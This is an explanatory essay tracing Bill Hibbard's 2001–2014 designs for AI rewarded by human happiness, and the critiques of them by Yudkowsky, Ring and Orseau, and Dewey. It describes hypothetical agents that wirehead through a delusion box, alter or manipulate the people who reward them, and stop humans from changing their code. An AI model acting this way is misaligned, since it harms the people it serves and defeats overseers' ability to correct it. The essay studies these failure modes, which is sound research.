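# How Bill Hibbard Revised His Proposal for AI Rewarded by Human Happiness, 2008 to 2014

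## What was the original proposal, and what had critics said against it?

Bill Hibbard is a computer scientist who, beginning in 2001, published a series of designs for keeping machines more intelligent than humans from harming people. His job was in scientific visualization, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center. He was the principal author of Vis5D and VisAD, free programs that turn weather simulations and other scientific data into interactive pictures, according to *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, an entry in the history archive of the computer graphics society ACM SIGGRAPH.

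Hibbard's first, simpler design rewarded machines for human happiness. After a long dispute over it, he replaced it between 2008 and 2014 with a design in which the machine learns its own model of the world and applies a rule to that model to judge possible futures. He tried to design the machine so that it would gain nothing by deceiving itself or altering the people it serves.

### The 2001 column

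*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) was a column in the periodical *Computer Graphics*. Some of the periodical's readers had recently heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard allowed about 100 years, but he expected the change to be drastic. He thought such a machine would be on close terms with billions of people at once, and that humans would understand its mind about as well as pets understand ours.

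Hibbard did not think rules could restrain such a machine. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics (for example, that a robot may not injure a human being) are ambiguous, as all laws are, and somebody has to judge how they apply. Hibbard pictured a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He based his alternative on how animals learn. Outcomes such as food or pain reinforce or discourage whatever an animal has just done, so whoever chooses a machine's values shapes everything it goes on to learn.

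Hibbard chose human happiness as the value to build into AI. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones, to provide positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. The more capable machines would also learn to predict human happiness, and these predictions would serve as values, as could predictions of people's health and wealth.

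Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He noted that if a machine's only aim were to maximize average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might count as success. His model was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, and he insisted that the machine have no values in its own interest. But the column contains no mathematics, and he did not explain how a learning machine could weigh one person's happiness against another's without reducing them to a single number.

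### Agents, rewards, utilities and models

Hibbard's later papers use a few standard terms. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Suppose a kitchen robot is an agent that cooks for one person, Ann, over three evenings. Its camera scores her smile between 0 and 1, and that score is the robot's *reward*, the number it receives at each step and tries to increase. *Reinforcement learning* is learning to act in ways that increase the reward received over time.

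Suppose serving cake on the first evening earns the robot a reward of 1, but Ann then feels ill and the next two evenings earn nothing. Soup earns 0.5 every evening. Which meal the robot serves depends on the *discount rate*, here a number between 0 and 1 by which the robot multiplies a reward once for each evening it has to wait. At a rate of 0.9, soup is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355, more than the cake's 1, so the robot serves soup. At 0.3, soup is worth only 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.045 = 0.695, so it serves cake.

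None of this works unless the robot can foresee the stomach ache. For that it needs a *world model*, which it learns from its past actions and observations and which predicts what will follow from each thing it might do. (Hibbard at first called this a simulation model, and later an environment model.)

A *utility function* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible history, meaning the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. One example is Ann's average smile score over the three evenings, 0.5 for the soup history and 0.33 for the cake history. A reward comes from outside, one step at a time, whereas a utility function belongs to the agent, which can apply it to histories that have not happened yet. A utility function also doesn't have to involve smiles. It could score the same evenings by how much of her dinner Ann eats.

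In 2001 Hibbard was concerned only with rewards. The part he wanted to hard-wire was the equivalent of the robot's smile scorer.

### Mannequins

Hibbard's most persistent critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose members were working on what they called Friendly AI. In May 2003 the two were arguing on the SL4 mailing list. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had attacked the institute for neglecting politics, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make things safer. Hibbard replied on 29 May that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, must start out with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, and that experts in human behavior must train the algorithm that recognizes happiness in faces, voices and body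 language.

Yudkowsky replied the same day. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy that rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The fault would not show up in testing, because the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that this describes a stupid machine. He held that intelligence means having a model of the world good enough to predict the long-term effects of behavior. He had made the same point to Yudkowsky in a message in December 2002. An intelligent machine's model would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby starts with simple values about milk and warmth and develops a rich attachment to its mother. Hibbard added that the sound of happiness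 in his wife's voice moved him, and that nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

A good world model and a discount rate near 1 answer part of the drug objection. A machine with both will avoid a drug that brings pleasure now and misery later, just as it avoids cake. They don't answer the mannequin objection. If the smile scorer gives a doll's painted smile a 1, the doll earns 1 every evening. At a discount rate of 0.9, that comes to 2.71 over three evenings, twice what soup earns with the real Ann. A better world model helps the robot predict its reward but doesn't change what the reward is for. Hibbard's examples of the baby and the husband show that human brains develop rich values from simple ones. He asserted that any truly intelligent AI would do the same, but he gave no mechanism.

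### Continual relearning

He did change the design soon afterwards, for a different reason. Hibbard observed in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) that the world keeps changing and that intelligent machines would change it faster, so a fixed recognizer of human happiness would go out of date. He therefore replaced it with two sets of learning processes that run simultaneously. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognizes. The other learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced by human happiness as the first set currently defines it.

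The paper also refined some details of the 2001 proposal. Hibbard wrote that designers should weight long-term happiness heavily, to rule out short-term pleasures that cause unhappiness later. They should probably count unhappiness for much more than happiness, so that the machine's efforts go to the people who need them. The machine could also go on counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no incentive to let unhappy people die. He regarded these details as political questions for an informed public to settle.

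So by the time the best-known attack on the 2001 column appeared, its author had already dropped the feature under attack.

### Smiley-faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a book chapter, later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 recipe as an example of technical failure, by which he meant code that does what the programmers wrote but not what they thought they had written. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling human faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley-face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

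Yudkowsky also told a story about tanks, which he repeated in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, with the warning that it may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake, but the Pentagon tests it and finds that it does no better than chance. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

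In his reply of 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation, and that the 2004 paper had superseded the idea. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, which smiley-faces would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because they make the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley-face from a human face.

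Yudkowsky's e-mail of 6 June had already denied that a bigger brain would help, saying that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong lesson from the same tank photographs. In a longer e-mail of 12 June, he made a distinction central to the dispute, between telling things apart and classifying them. Telling two images apart is trivial, because any computer can check whether their pixels differ. Deciding which images count as smiles is a different kind of task, because the answer is not in the images. Suppose the training examples are three smiles on one side and some dogs, cats, boats and a car on the other, and the machine is later given new smiles, galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley-faces. It could group the smiley-faces with the smiles or leave them out, and either way of sorting would fit the training examples perfectly.

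*Magical Categories* calculates how large this problem can be. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ such images. A concept is any way of dividing all of them into "yes" and "no", so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ concepts. Each labeled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, but any practical number of examples still leaves an enormous number. The concept the machine learns therefore depends mostly on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of its learning method to favor some concepts over others. That bias may happen to favor the concept the designers intended, but the examples alone don't guarantee it.

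I think Yudkowsky has the better of this part of the argument, at least against the 2001 design.

 

In his public reply, Hibbard himself described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two really are separate, a highly skilled machine can still have a crude motive, so it could tell a smiley-face from a person and still collect reward for both. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side and called his reaction "quite reasonable". Loosemore argued that a machine that intelligent would have ample evidence that its own reasoning can go wrong, and would treat its programmers' protests as a sign that it had. That would correct a mistaken belief, but it would correct the machine's behavior only if the designers had given it some motive to do what they meant, and the 2001 proposal includes none.

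### The appeal to consensus

Hibbard gave a better answer in his last reply, on 15 June 2006. He accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and explained how it would come to do so. He argued that people understand each other because they largely agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn that consensus if agreement with humans reinforces its learning of classifications. He accepted that there will be borderline cases, but said that hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley-face is a human.

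The argument depends on the 2004 design, because nothing in the 2001 design rewards agreement once the engineers have hard-wired recognition. Hibbard acknowledged this when he repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to quote the newer paper. He was still not sure that hard-wiring had to end badly, and said he had made the change because humans might one day evolve into other physical forms. He admitted error more fully in 2012. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation because he found the newer text less clear to outsiders, but he added a footnote about the 2004 design.

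He also thought the new design had the old problem. If human agreement now defines happiness, something has to recognize agreement, and a machine might accept tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard quoted this passage in his reply but answered only the accompanying remark about neural networks. The omission matters because the 2004 scheme is circular, since the humans whose agreement counts are the ones the machine currently recognizes as human. If that set came to include something that was not a person, its "agreement" would help decide who counted in the next round. Starting from an accurate set makes this less likely. Hibbard could reasonably say that a machine that began with the human consensus would tend to stay near it, but he did not show that it must.

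Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber to the list, raised a different objection. He did not dispute that the machine could recognize happiness, but wrote that it would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. In an exchange of 8 June 2006, Hibbard answered that the machine should go by long-term life satisfaction. He said that most people see this in those who are active, loved and busy with meaningful work, not in someone whose pleasure centers are permanently on, and that the machine would too. Powell replied that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would consider only what made them happy. Hibbard responded that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions.

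Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Magical Categories*, arguing that a machine with exactly Hibbard's own concept of a smile would, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles. More accurate recognition would not prevent this, because the faces would be real. Continual relearning may make the problem worse, because a machine that can alter people can also alter what they agree to call happiness.

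## What did the 2008 version change, and what did it leave exposed?

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) contains the last and fullest version of the happiness proposal. Hibbard had presented the paper as a talk in May 2007, according to the list of his work in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. Most of it is about politics. People live together on the assumption that everybody has roughly the same intelligence, the same basic motives and a limited life span, and Hibbard expected technology to make all three assumptions false. A person can know about 200 others well, but a large server might one day know billions, and could then predict and influence how almost everyone votes and spends.

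He therefore proposed a bargain in which a mind may have much more than normal human intelligence only if it values "the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". This condition would apply to machines and to people who enhance their own brains. It also widened the group the machine serves, since the 2004 paper mentioned only humans.

### The four parts

Hibbard described a mind as a reinforcement learner with four parts: reinforcement values, algorithms for learning behavior, a simulation model of the world and a discount rate. The kitchen robot has the same four parts.

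Hibbard admitted that nobody yet knew how to build learning algorithms or simulation models good enough for real intelligence. But he thought designers could already discuss which values and discount rate to choose, and his safeguards are mostly about those two choices.

The simulation model has a separate reward for predicting accurately. So the kitchen robot would have one score for how well it predicts Ann's evenings and another for how satisfied she is with her life. Hibbard also accepted that the machine must combine the happiness of many minds into a single reinforcement value, although in 2001 he had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number. He gave no formula for combining them.

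### The safeguards

Few of the 2008 safeguards were new. The 2004 paper already included the long-term weighting, the heavier weight on unhappiness, the rule about the dead and the relearning. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) added life satisfaction and the limit on computing resources. The slides for the talk list all the safeguards in five lines under the bargain, with the warning "This will require attention to detail".

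Rewarding the machine for people's long-term life satisfaction instead of their momentary happiness is meant to keep it from drugging them into euphoria. Hibbard considered a complex formula for human well-being but preferred to let people express their own, because he thought this best respected their freedom. The discount rate must also strongly favor the long term, or the machine will still choose immediate pleasures, such as serving people cake.

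Hibbard's answer to both the mannequins and a changing humanity was to have the machine relearn who is human and how humans show emotion. The 2004 paper relied on the humans the machine currently recognized, while the 2008 paper has it learn by agreement with "the general human consensus". That sounds less circular, but the machine still has to work out who belongs to the consensus before it can consult them. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard called it absurd to think that humans would recognize people more accurately than a super-intelligent machine, but this again addresses the machine's skill rather than its motive.

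The heavier weight on unhappiness steers the machine toward people who are badly off. Hibbard wrote that it would also avoid a tyranny of the majority, in which most people want to oppress a few, but it does so only when the majority is small. Suppose each person has a happiness score between −1 and 1, and the machine multiplies negative scores by three. Oppressing one person takes the victim from 0 to −1 and each oppressor from 0 to 0.4. Three oppressors gain a total of 1.2, which is less than the weighted loss of 3, so the machine does not help them. Eight oppressors gain 3.2, so it does. If the machine adds people's scores together, a large enough majority can outweigh any fixed weight, and majorities could be very large because Hibbard's machine was supposed to serve billions of people.

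In the 2005 essay, Hibbard used a stricter rule from the philosopher John Rawls, which was to maximize the happiness of the least happy people. Under that rule, the happiness of oppressors can't outweigh the unhappiness of their victims, however many oppressors there are. But Hibbard saw that the machine might then devote all its efforts to one inconsolable person. By 2008 he had replaced the rule with the weighting but kept the claim about majorities.

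If the machine adds up only the happiness of the living, the death of someone at −0.9 raises the total. Counting the dead as maximally unhappy, at −1, makes the same death lower it. Most of this protection comes from the possibility that a living person may recover, since a dead person stays at −1 permanently. The protection is therefore weakest for people who cannot recover, the group for whom Hibbard introduced the rule.

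The limit on computing resources follows from the separate reward for prediction, because a machine could predict better by taking resources that people need. Hibbard allowed it to add computing power only when its simulation model predicts that the gain in accuracy will make others happier on balance. In 2004 he had written that human happiness should be the only value reinforcing what the machine does in the outside world. If designers could enforce that, the machine would already seize a power station only if doing so increased human happiness, and the extra rule would be unnecessary. Perhaps he doubted that designers could keep the two rewards separate.

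### Changing the people

These safeguards address what counts as satisfaction, how to add it up, or when the machine may expand, but none addresses how the satisfaction comes about. Powell's objection therefore still applies, because the reward depends on what people will express in future, and a capable machine can raise it either by improving their lives or by making them easier to satisfy. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that the machine would modify people, and that the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions all contained this error.

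Suppose the robot could give Ann a treatment lasting ten evenings, during which she is miserable and it earns nothing. Afterwards she is sincerely content with anything, and it earns 1 every evening from then on. Soup would go on earning 0.5. If both continue indefinitely and the discount rate is $\gamma$, their values are:

$$\text{soup} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{treatment} = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

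At a rate of 0.9, soup is worth 5 and the treatment about 3.5, so the robot leaves Ann alone. At 0.99, soup is worth 50 and the treatment about 90, so the robot treats her. The safeguard that protects her from cake makes altering her more rewarding for the robot, because ten bad evenings count for little beside a permanent gain. Weighting unhappiness more heavily doesn't change the robot's choice here. If each miserable evening scores −3 instead of 0, the treatment is still worth about 62, compared with 50 for soup.

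The other safeguards aren't much more effective. Ann is alive, so the rule about the dead doesn't apply. If the robot needs more computers to treat everybody, the satisfaction it predicts will justify them. The best defense is the consensus, since unaltered people would probably refuse to call the new Ann satisfied, much as Hibbard had told Powell in 2006. But this works only while unaltered people make up the consensus, and the machine would gain by altering them too. It might not need surgery, because if it knew billions of people well and talked with them, it could lower their expectations by conversation.

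Extending the bargain to all intelligent minds would also let the machine increase its reward by building new minds that are satisfied with very little. Hibbard didn't specify whether the reward was a total or an average, but enough of these minds would raise either.

Hibbard could hardly have solved this by forbidding the machine to change anyone, because he looked forward to "upgraded humans" free of xenophobia and expected them and the artificial minds to counsel everybody else to resist their xenophobic urges. The 2008 reward is the same for counseling someone as for rewiring them if both lead to the same expressions of satisfaction, though most people would see a great difference between the two. His eventual fix was to have the machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, as he summarizes in the preface to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

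### Was it already model-based?

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent compute its utility from the model of the world it has learned. Hibbard presented this as a new idea for agents that must learn their models, but he named his 2008 paper as "one previous reference" because the machines in it learn and constantly relearn to recognize humans and their emotions.

We can test the claim by supposing that the robot tapes a photograph of a smiling Ann over its camera. If its reward is the score of whatever the camera shows, it now earns 1 every evening. In the notation of the 2012 paper, such an agent has the utility function $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, where the utility of a history $h$ is the reward in its latest observation. But if the robot computes its utility from its world model, the photograph doesn't increase its utility. According to the model, the robot put the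 picture there itself, the picture carries no information about Ann, and she has had no dinner.

The 2008 design looks more like the robot that scores the camera image. Hibbard listed the reinforcement values and the simulation model as separate parts. The machine would use the model to trace causes and predict results, but he did not write that it should compute its reward from the model.

His claim still has some merit. In the 2012 design, a designer might specify "John Smith" and "healthy", and the machine would look for whatever in its model matches. Learning to recognize people and their emotions is a similar task. The 2004 paper had also allowed for one learning process's representations to play a role in another's reward. And the rule about the dead requires a model, because a dead person expresses nothing that a camera could record. The machine has to remember who existed and infer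 that they have died.

The 2008 paper contains most of the parts of a model-based utility function, including a world model that helps the machine predict its reward, but nothing in the paper makes the reward depend on that model. Making it do so would not have protected Ann from the treatment, because an accurate model would have shown that she was satisfied.

### Toward a theory of agents

The 2008 paper has no equations. Hibbard found the mathematics he needed in the work of Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had defined an ideal reward-seeking agent and proved theorems about it. Hutter and Shane Legg later used the same framework to define intelligence. Hibbard cited their definition against Yudkowsky in 2006 and began contributing to the theory himself in March 2008, at the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence.

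In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, his paper for that conference, Hibbard analyzed a game between two programs. On each round a predictor and an evader both choose 0 or 1, and the predictor wins if the choices match. He proved that a predictor with enough computing power eventually wins every round against any evader that works within a given time limit. The predictor runs all the evader programs up to a certain length, discards those that disagree with its opponent's moves so far, and copies the next move of the first one left. Each wrong program can cause only a limited number of losses before the predictor discards it. The same proof works when the evader has more computing power.

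He also ran experiments with simple players that learned from lookup tables. Winning a round enlarged a player's table, and losing shrank it. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the table space, though frequent random moves could keep the game stable. He concluded that AI threatens to give control to a small group of people. The result also makes the 2008 limit on computing look harder to keep, since a machine that obeyed the limit could lose to one that did not.

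In the paper, Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky, who hoped for a proof that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved. Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard added that intentions are also physical, because some machine has to implement them, so the same limit applies to proofs about them.

A year later, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard examined Legg and Hutter's definition itself:

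$$V_\mu^\pi = E\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} w_i r_i\right) \qquad\qquad V^\pi = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The left-hand formula gives the value of an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, which is the weighted total reward the agent can expect. Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The right-hand formula measures the agent's intelligence by adding up its values in all computable environments. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

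Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, and Hibbard showed that this can ruin the intelligence measure. For any environment, someone could design a computer that produces it from a one-bit program, which gives it a weight of 1/2. If every other program on that computer has to begin with a long string of zeros, all the other environments together weigh almost nothing. An agent's intelligence is then almost exactly half its value in the favored environment, however badly it does elsewhere. Hibbard suggested using an ordinary programming language instead, and argued that finite models are more realistic because the physical universe is finite. He continued to prefer finite models in his later designs.

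The important symbol for Hibbard's safety proposal is $r_i$, the reward, which the agent receives from the environment as a number. The theory doesn't specify what the reward is for, so an agent that obtains it by altering its users scores as well as one that obtains it by helping them. In 2003 Hibbard had answered the mannequin objection by saying that only a stupid machine would behave that way. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the machine would be intelligent as long as it kept receiving the reward.

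He did not draw that conclusion right away. At the 2011 conference, he proposed another measure of intelligence in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011). It sorts environments into increasingly difficult sets and scores an agent by the hardest set it can pass. Alexander and Hibbard extended this measure in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). His other 2011 conference paper, *Societies of Intelligent Agents*, modeled an economy in which agents exchange reward for greater information-processing capacity. He hypothesized that the agents' intelligence would diverge widely. Citing the 2008 paper, he again recommended licensing minds more intelligent than humans only if their values are altruistic.

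So in August 2011 he still stood by the bargain. At the same conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented a paper on agents that deceive themselves, and Daniel Dewey presented one on agents that earn their rewards without doing what their designers wanted. Hibbard responded to both in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which he submitted on 1 September.

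## Why would a reward-seeking machine deceive itself or take over its reward?

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted wires in rats' brains and gave the rats a bar that sent current through the wires. When a wire ended in the brain's reward center, the rat worked hard to press the bar. In later experiments, rats preferred the current to food, to the point of starvation. The term *wireheading*, which comes from these experiments, means gaining reward by acting on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the designers meant to encourage.

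Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of artificial agent would do the same. They, Dewey and Hibbard all reasoned within Hutter's theory of agents.

### The framework

Time passes in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. Its interaction history is the whole sequence so far:

$$h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$$

The length of the history, written $|h|$, is the number of steps. For the kitchen robot, each step is an evening, each action is a meal, and each observation is what the camera records, including the smile score.

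The agent doesn't know how its world works, so it considers many computer programs that might describe it. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations as output. The agent starts with a degree of belief in each program, $\rho(q)$. The probability of a history is the total belief in the programs that would have produced it:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q)$$

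Every observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. In AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined, $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits, so simple explanations start with more weight. Suppose only two programs fit everything the robot has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. If it predicts that Ann will smile at fish tomorrow, and the longer one predicts that she won't, the robot gives the smile a probability of 8/9.

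The agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to histories with high utility, $u(h)$. The simplest version of the equations is the one used by Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012):

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha) \qquad\qquad v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

$ha$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $hao$ adds the observation that comes next. The left-hand equation gives the value of a history as its utility now plus the discount rate $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. The right-hand equation gives the value of an action as the average value of everything the agent might observe next, weighted by probability. Each equation uses the other, so the agent works through a tree of possible futures and takes the action with the highest $v(ha)$.

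On the last evening, the robot only has to consider that evening's smile score. Suppose it expects cake to earn a score of 1 with probability 0.3 and a score of 0.2 with probability 0.7. Cake's expected score is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. Soup reliably earns 0.5, so the robot serves soup.

For a reinforcement learner such as AIXI or the robot, $u(h)$ is just the latest reward. Ann does not appear in the equations, so she affects the robot's choices only through the number it receives from the camera.

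### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action of an agent with a box has two parts, $a = (d, a_e)$. The part $a_e$ is an ordinary act, such as serving soup, and $d$ is a small program for the box to run. The world produces an observation $o_e$, and the agent receives $d(o_e)$ instead.

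The photograph taped over the robot's camera is a crude version of $d$, and reprogramming the chip that computes the smile score is a better one. Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent any such shortcut.

The agent has to learn whether it has a box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having one, and let $r$ be the average reward per step it expects from honest work in a world with a box. If the box exists, the agent can use it to set its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. Trying to use a box that doesn't exist might earn nothing, so the expected reward from trying is at least $P$ per step.

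An agent that abstains earns $r$ on average if the box exists. Ring and Orseau made no assumption about how well honest work pays in worlds without a box, so they allowed it the maximum there. Abstaining is therefore worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

$$P > rP + (1-P), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If it earns 0.95, the threshold rises to about 0.95. When honest work earns more, the agent must be surer of the box before it switches, but as long as honest work earns less than 1, a high enough level of confidence will make it switch.

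The true threshold is probably lower, because the robot has no reason to expect perfect rewards in every world without a box. If it expects 0.6 from honest work in either case, abstaining is worth 0.6, and the robot switches once $P$ exceeds 0.6.

Ring and Orseau presented this reasoning as "arguments", not proofs, and Hibbard also noted that they are incomplete. The largest assumption is that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. A robot that has never had anything over its camera might never discover what a photograph placed there would do. But designers could hardly rely on that, because a machine with a good world model could work out the effect from what it knows about cameras.

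Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observed that the delusion box is an exact counterpart of the bar for reward-seeking agents. In both cases the animal or agent does something that directly raises the reward it receives. There is no exact counterpart for agents without a reward signal, but he thought the box extended the idea to them naturally.

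### Agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge

Ring and Orseau examined three such agents, which differ from the reinforcement learner only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

A *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal. This can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the utility. Suppose the goal is a picture of Ann's empty plate. Cooking the dinner and waiting for her to eat it takes five steps, while the box could produce the picture in two. Using the box is worth at least $P/4$ and cooking at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/8. It needs much less confidence in the box than the reinforcement learner did, because the box is faster as well as more reliable.

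A *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as a blank screen, because that is easier to predict than the world. This is a problem for Hibbard's 2008 design, in which the world model had its own reward for accurate prediction, because a machine could earn that reward by covering its camera.

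The exception is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, counted at a single step some distance in the future. It prefers histories that it considered improbable, because every surprise eliminates some of the programs that might describe its world. The pictures it programs the box to show eliminate very few, because they are consistent with every world that contains a box. With those pictures, $\rho(h)$ can't fall below the total probability of those worlds. By watching the real world, the agent can narrow the possibilities toward the one true program, which has a much smaller probability. It therefore has a reason to leave the box alone, or at least not to use it all the time.

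Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. One weakness of their argument is that it requires a box with no source of random noise, because static is always surprising and an agent that seeks surprises could watch it forever. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and let it change the channel. The TV drastically slowed the agent's learning.

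Hibbard objected that the knowledge-seeker is too specialized, since people will want machines for many other purposes. A kitchen robot that sought only knowledge might serve Ann spoiled fish to see what happened. He meant model-based utility functions to work for a variety of human-designed agents.

### A deluded agent can still be dangerous

"Self-delusion" is a slightly misleading name for what the reinforcement learner does, because it needs to change only its reward. It can leave the rest of the camera's output intact and still detect that Ann is hungry. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, however, have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the real environment.

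An agent that can see and plan, and already receives the maximum reward, can still lose that reward if somebody alters its program. Ring and Orseau considered a simplified case in which the environment may replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box's output to 0. They argued that the best reward-seeking agent would then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. So an agent that has taken over its reward wouldn't necessarily stay passive, because if it expected people to interfere, it would have a reason to stop them.

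In his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents rewarded by humans might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their teachers. He was less worried about an agent tampering with its reward when that reward serves its survival. He thought AIXI would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. Ring and Orseau's argument weakens this view, because a reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and still observe the threats around it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before them that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

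### Dewey's alternative

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected to reinforcement learning itself. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximize expected reward, but that is not what any human wants it to achieve. Its designers get what they want only as long as providing it is the agent's best way to earn reward. An agent powerful enough to change its surroundings may find a better way to earn reward.

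Dewey proposed agents that he called *value learners*. Instead of receiving a reward, a value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and weights each one by how probable it is, given the evidence, that this is the right one:

$$u(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.25 to the smile score on its camera and 0.75 to how much dinner Ann eats. Taping up the photograph scores 1 on smiles and 0 on dinner, for a total of 0.25. Soup scores 0.5 on smiles and 0.8 on dinner, for a total of 0.725, so the robot serves soup. Further evidence about what Ann wants will change the weights.

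The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and the weights depend on a history that the agent's own actions partly determine. If the robot could persuade Ann to say that only the smile score matters, and it had to count her statement as evidence, the photograph would be worth 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

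### Two different failures

Taping up the photograph changes what the robot sees, while the treatment that makes Ann content with anything changes the source of the robot's reward. The delusion box models the first case, and Hutter's manipulated teachers are closer to the second. Dewey's argument covers any change to the environment that earns reward without giving the designers what they want. Hibbard cited it when he found that an agent drawing its values from people would be motivated to change those people. He came to treat this as a separate problem that needed its own solution.

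*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) later gave a longer list of ways reward-seeking agents can go wrong, including wireheading, delusion boxes and badly specified rewards, with remedies for each.

### What trained models do when they can reach the reward

Ring, Orseau and Dewey reasoned about agents that calculate the best action and take it. Developers instead train language models by strengthening whatever behavior has earned reward, and the resulting model doesn't necessarily plan for reward at all. Whether such models behave like the agents in the theory is an empirical question.

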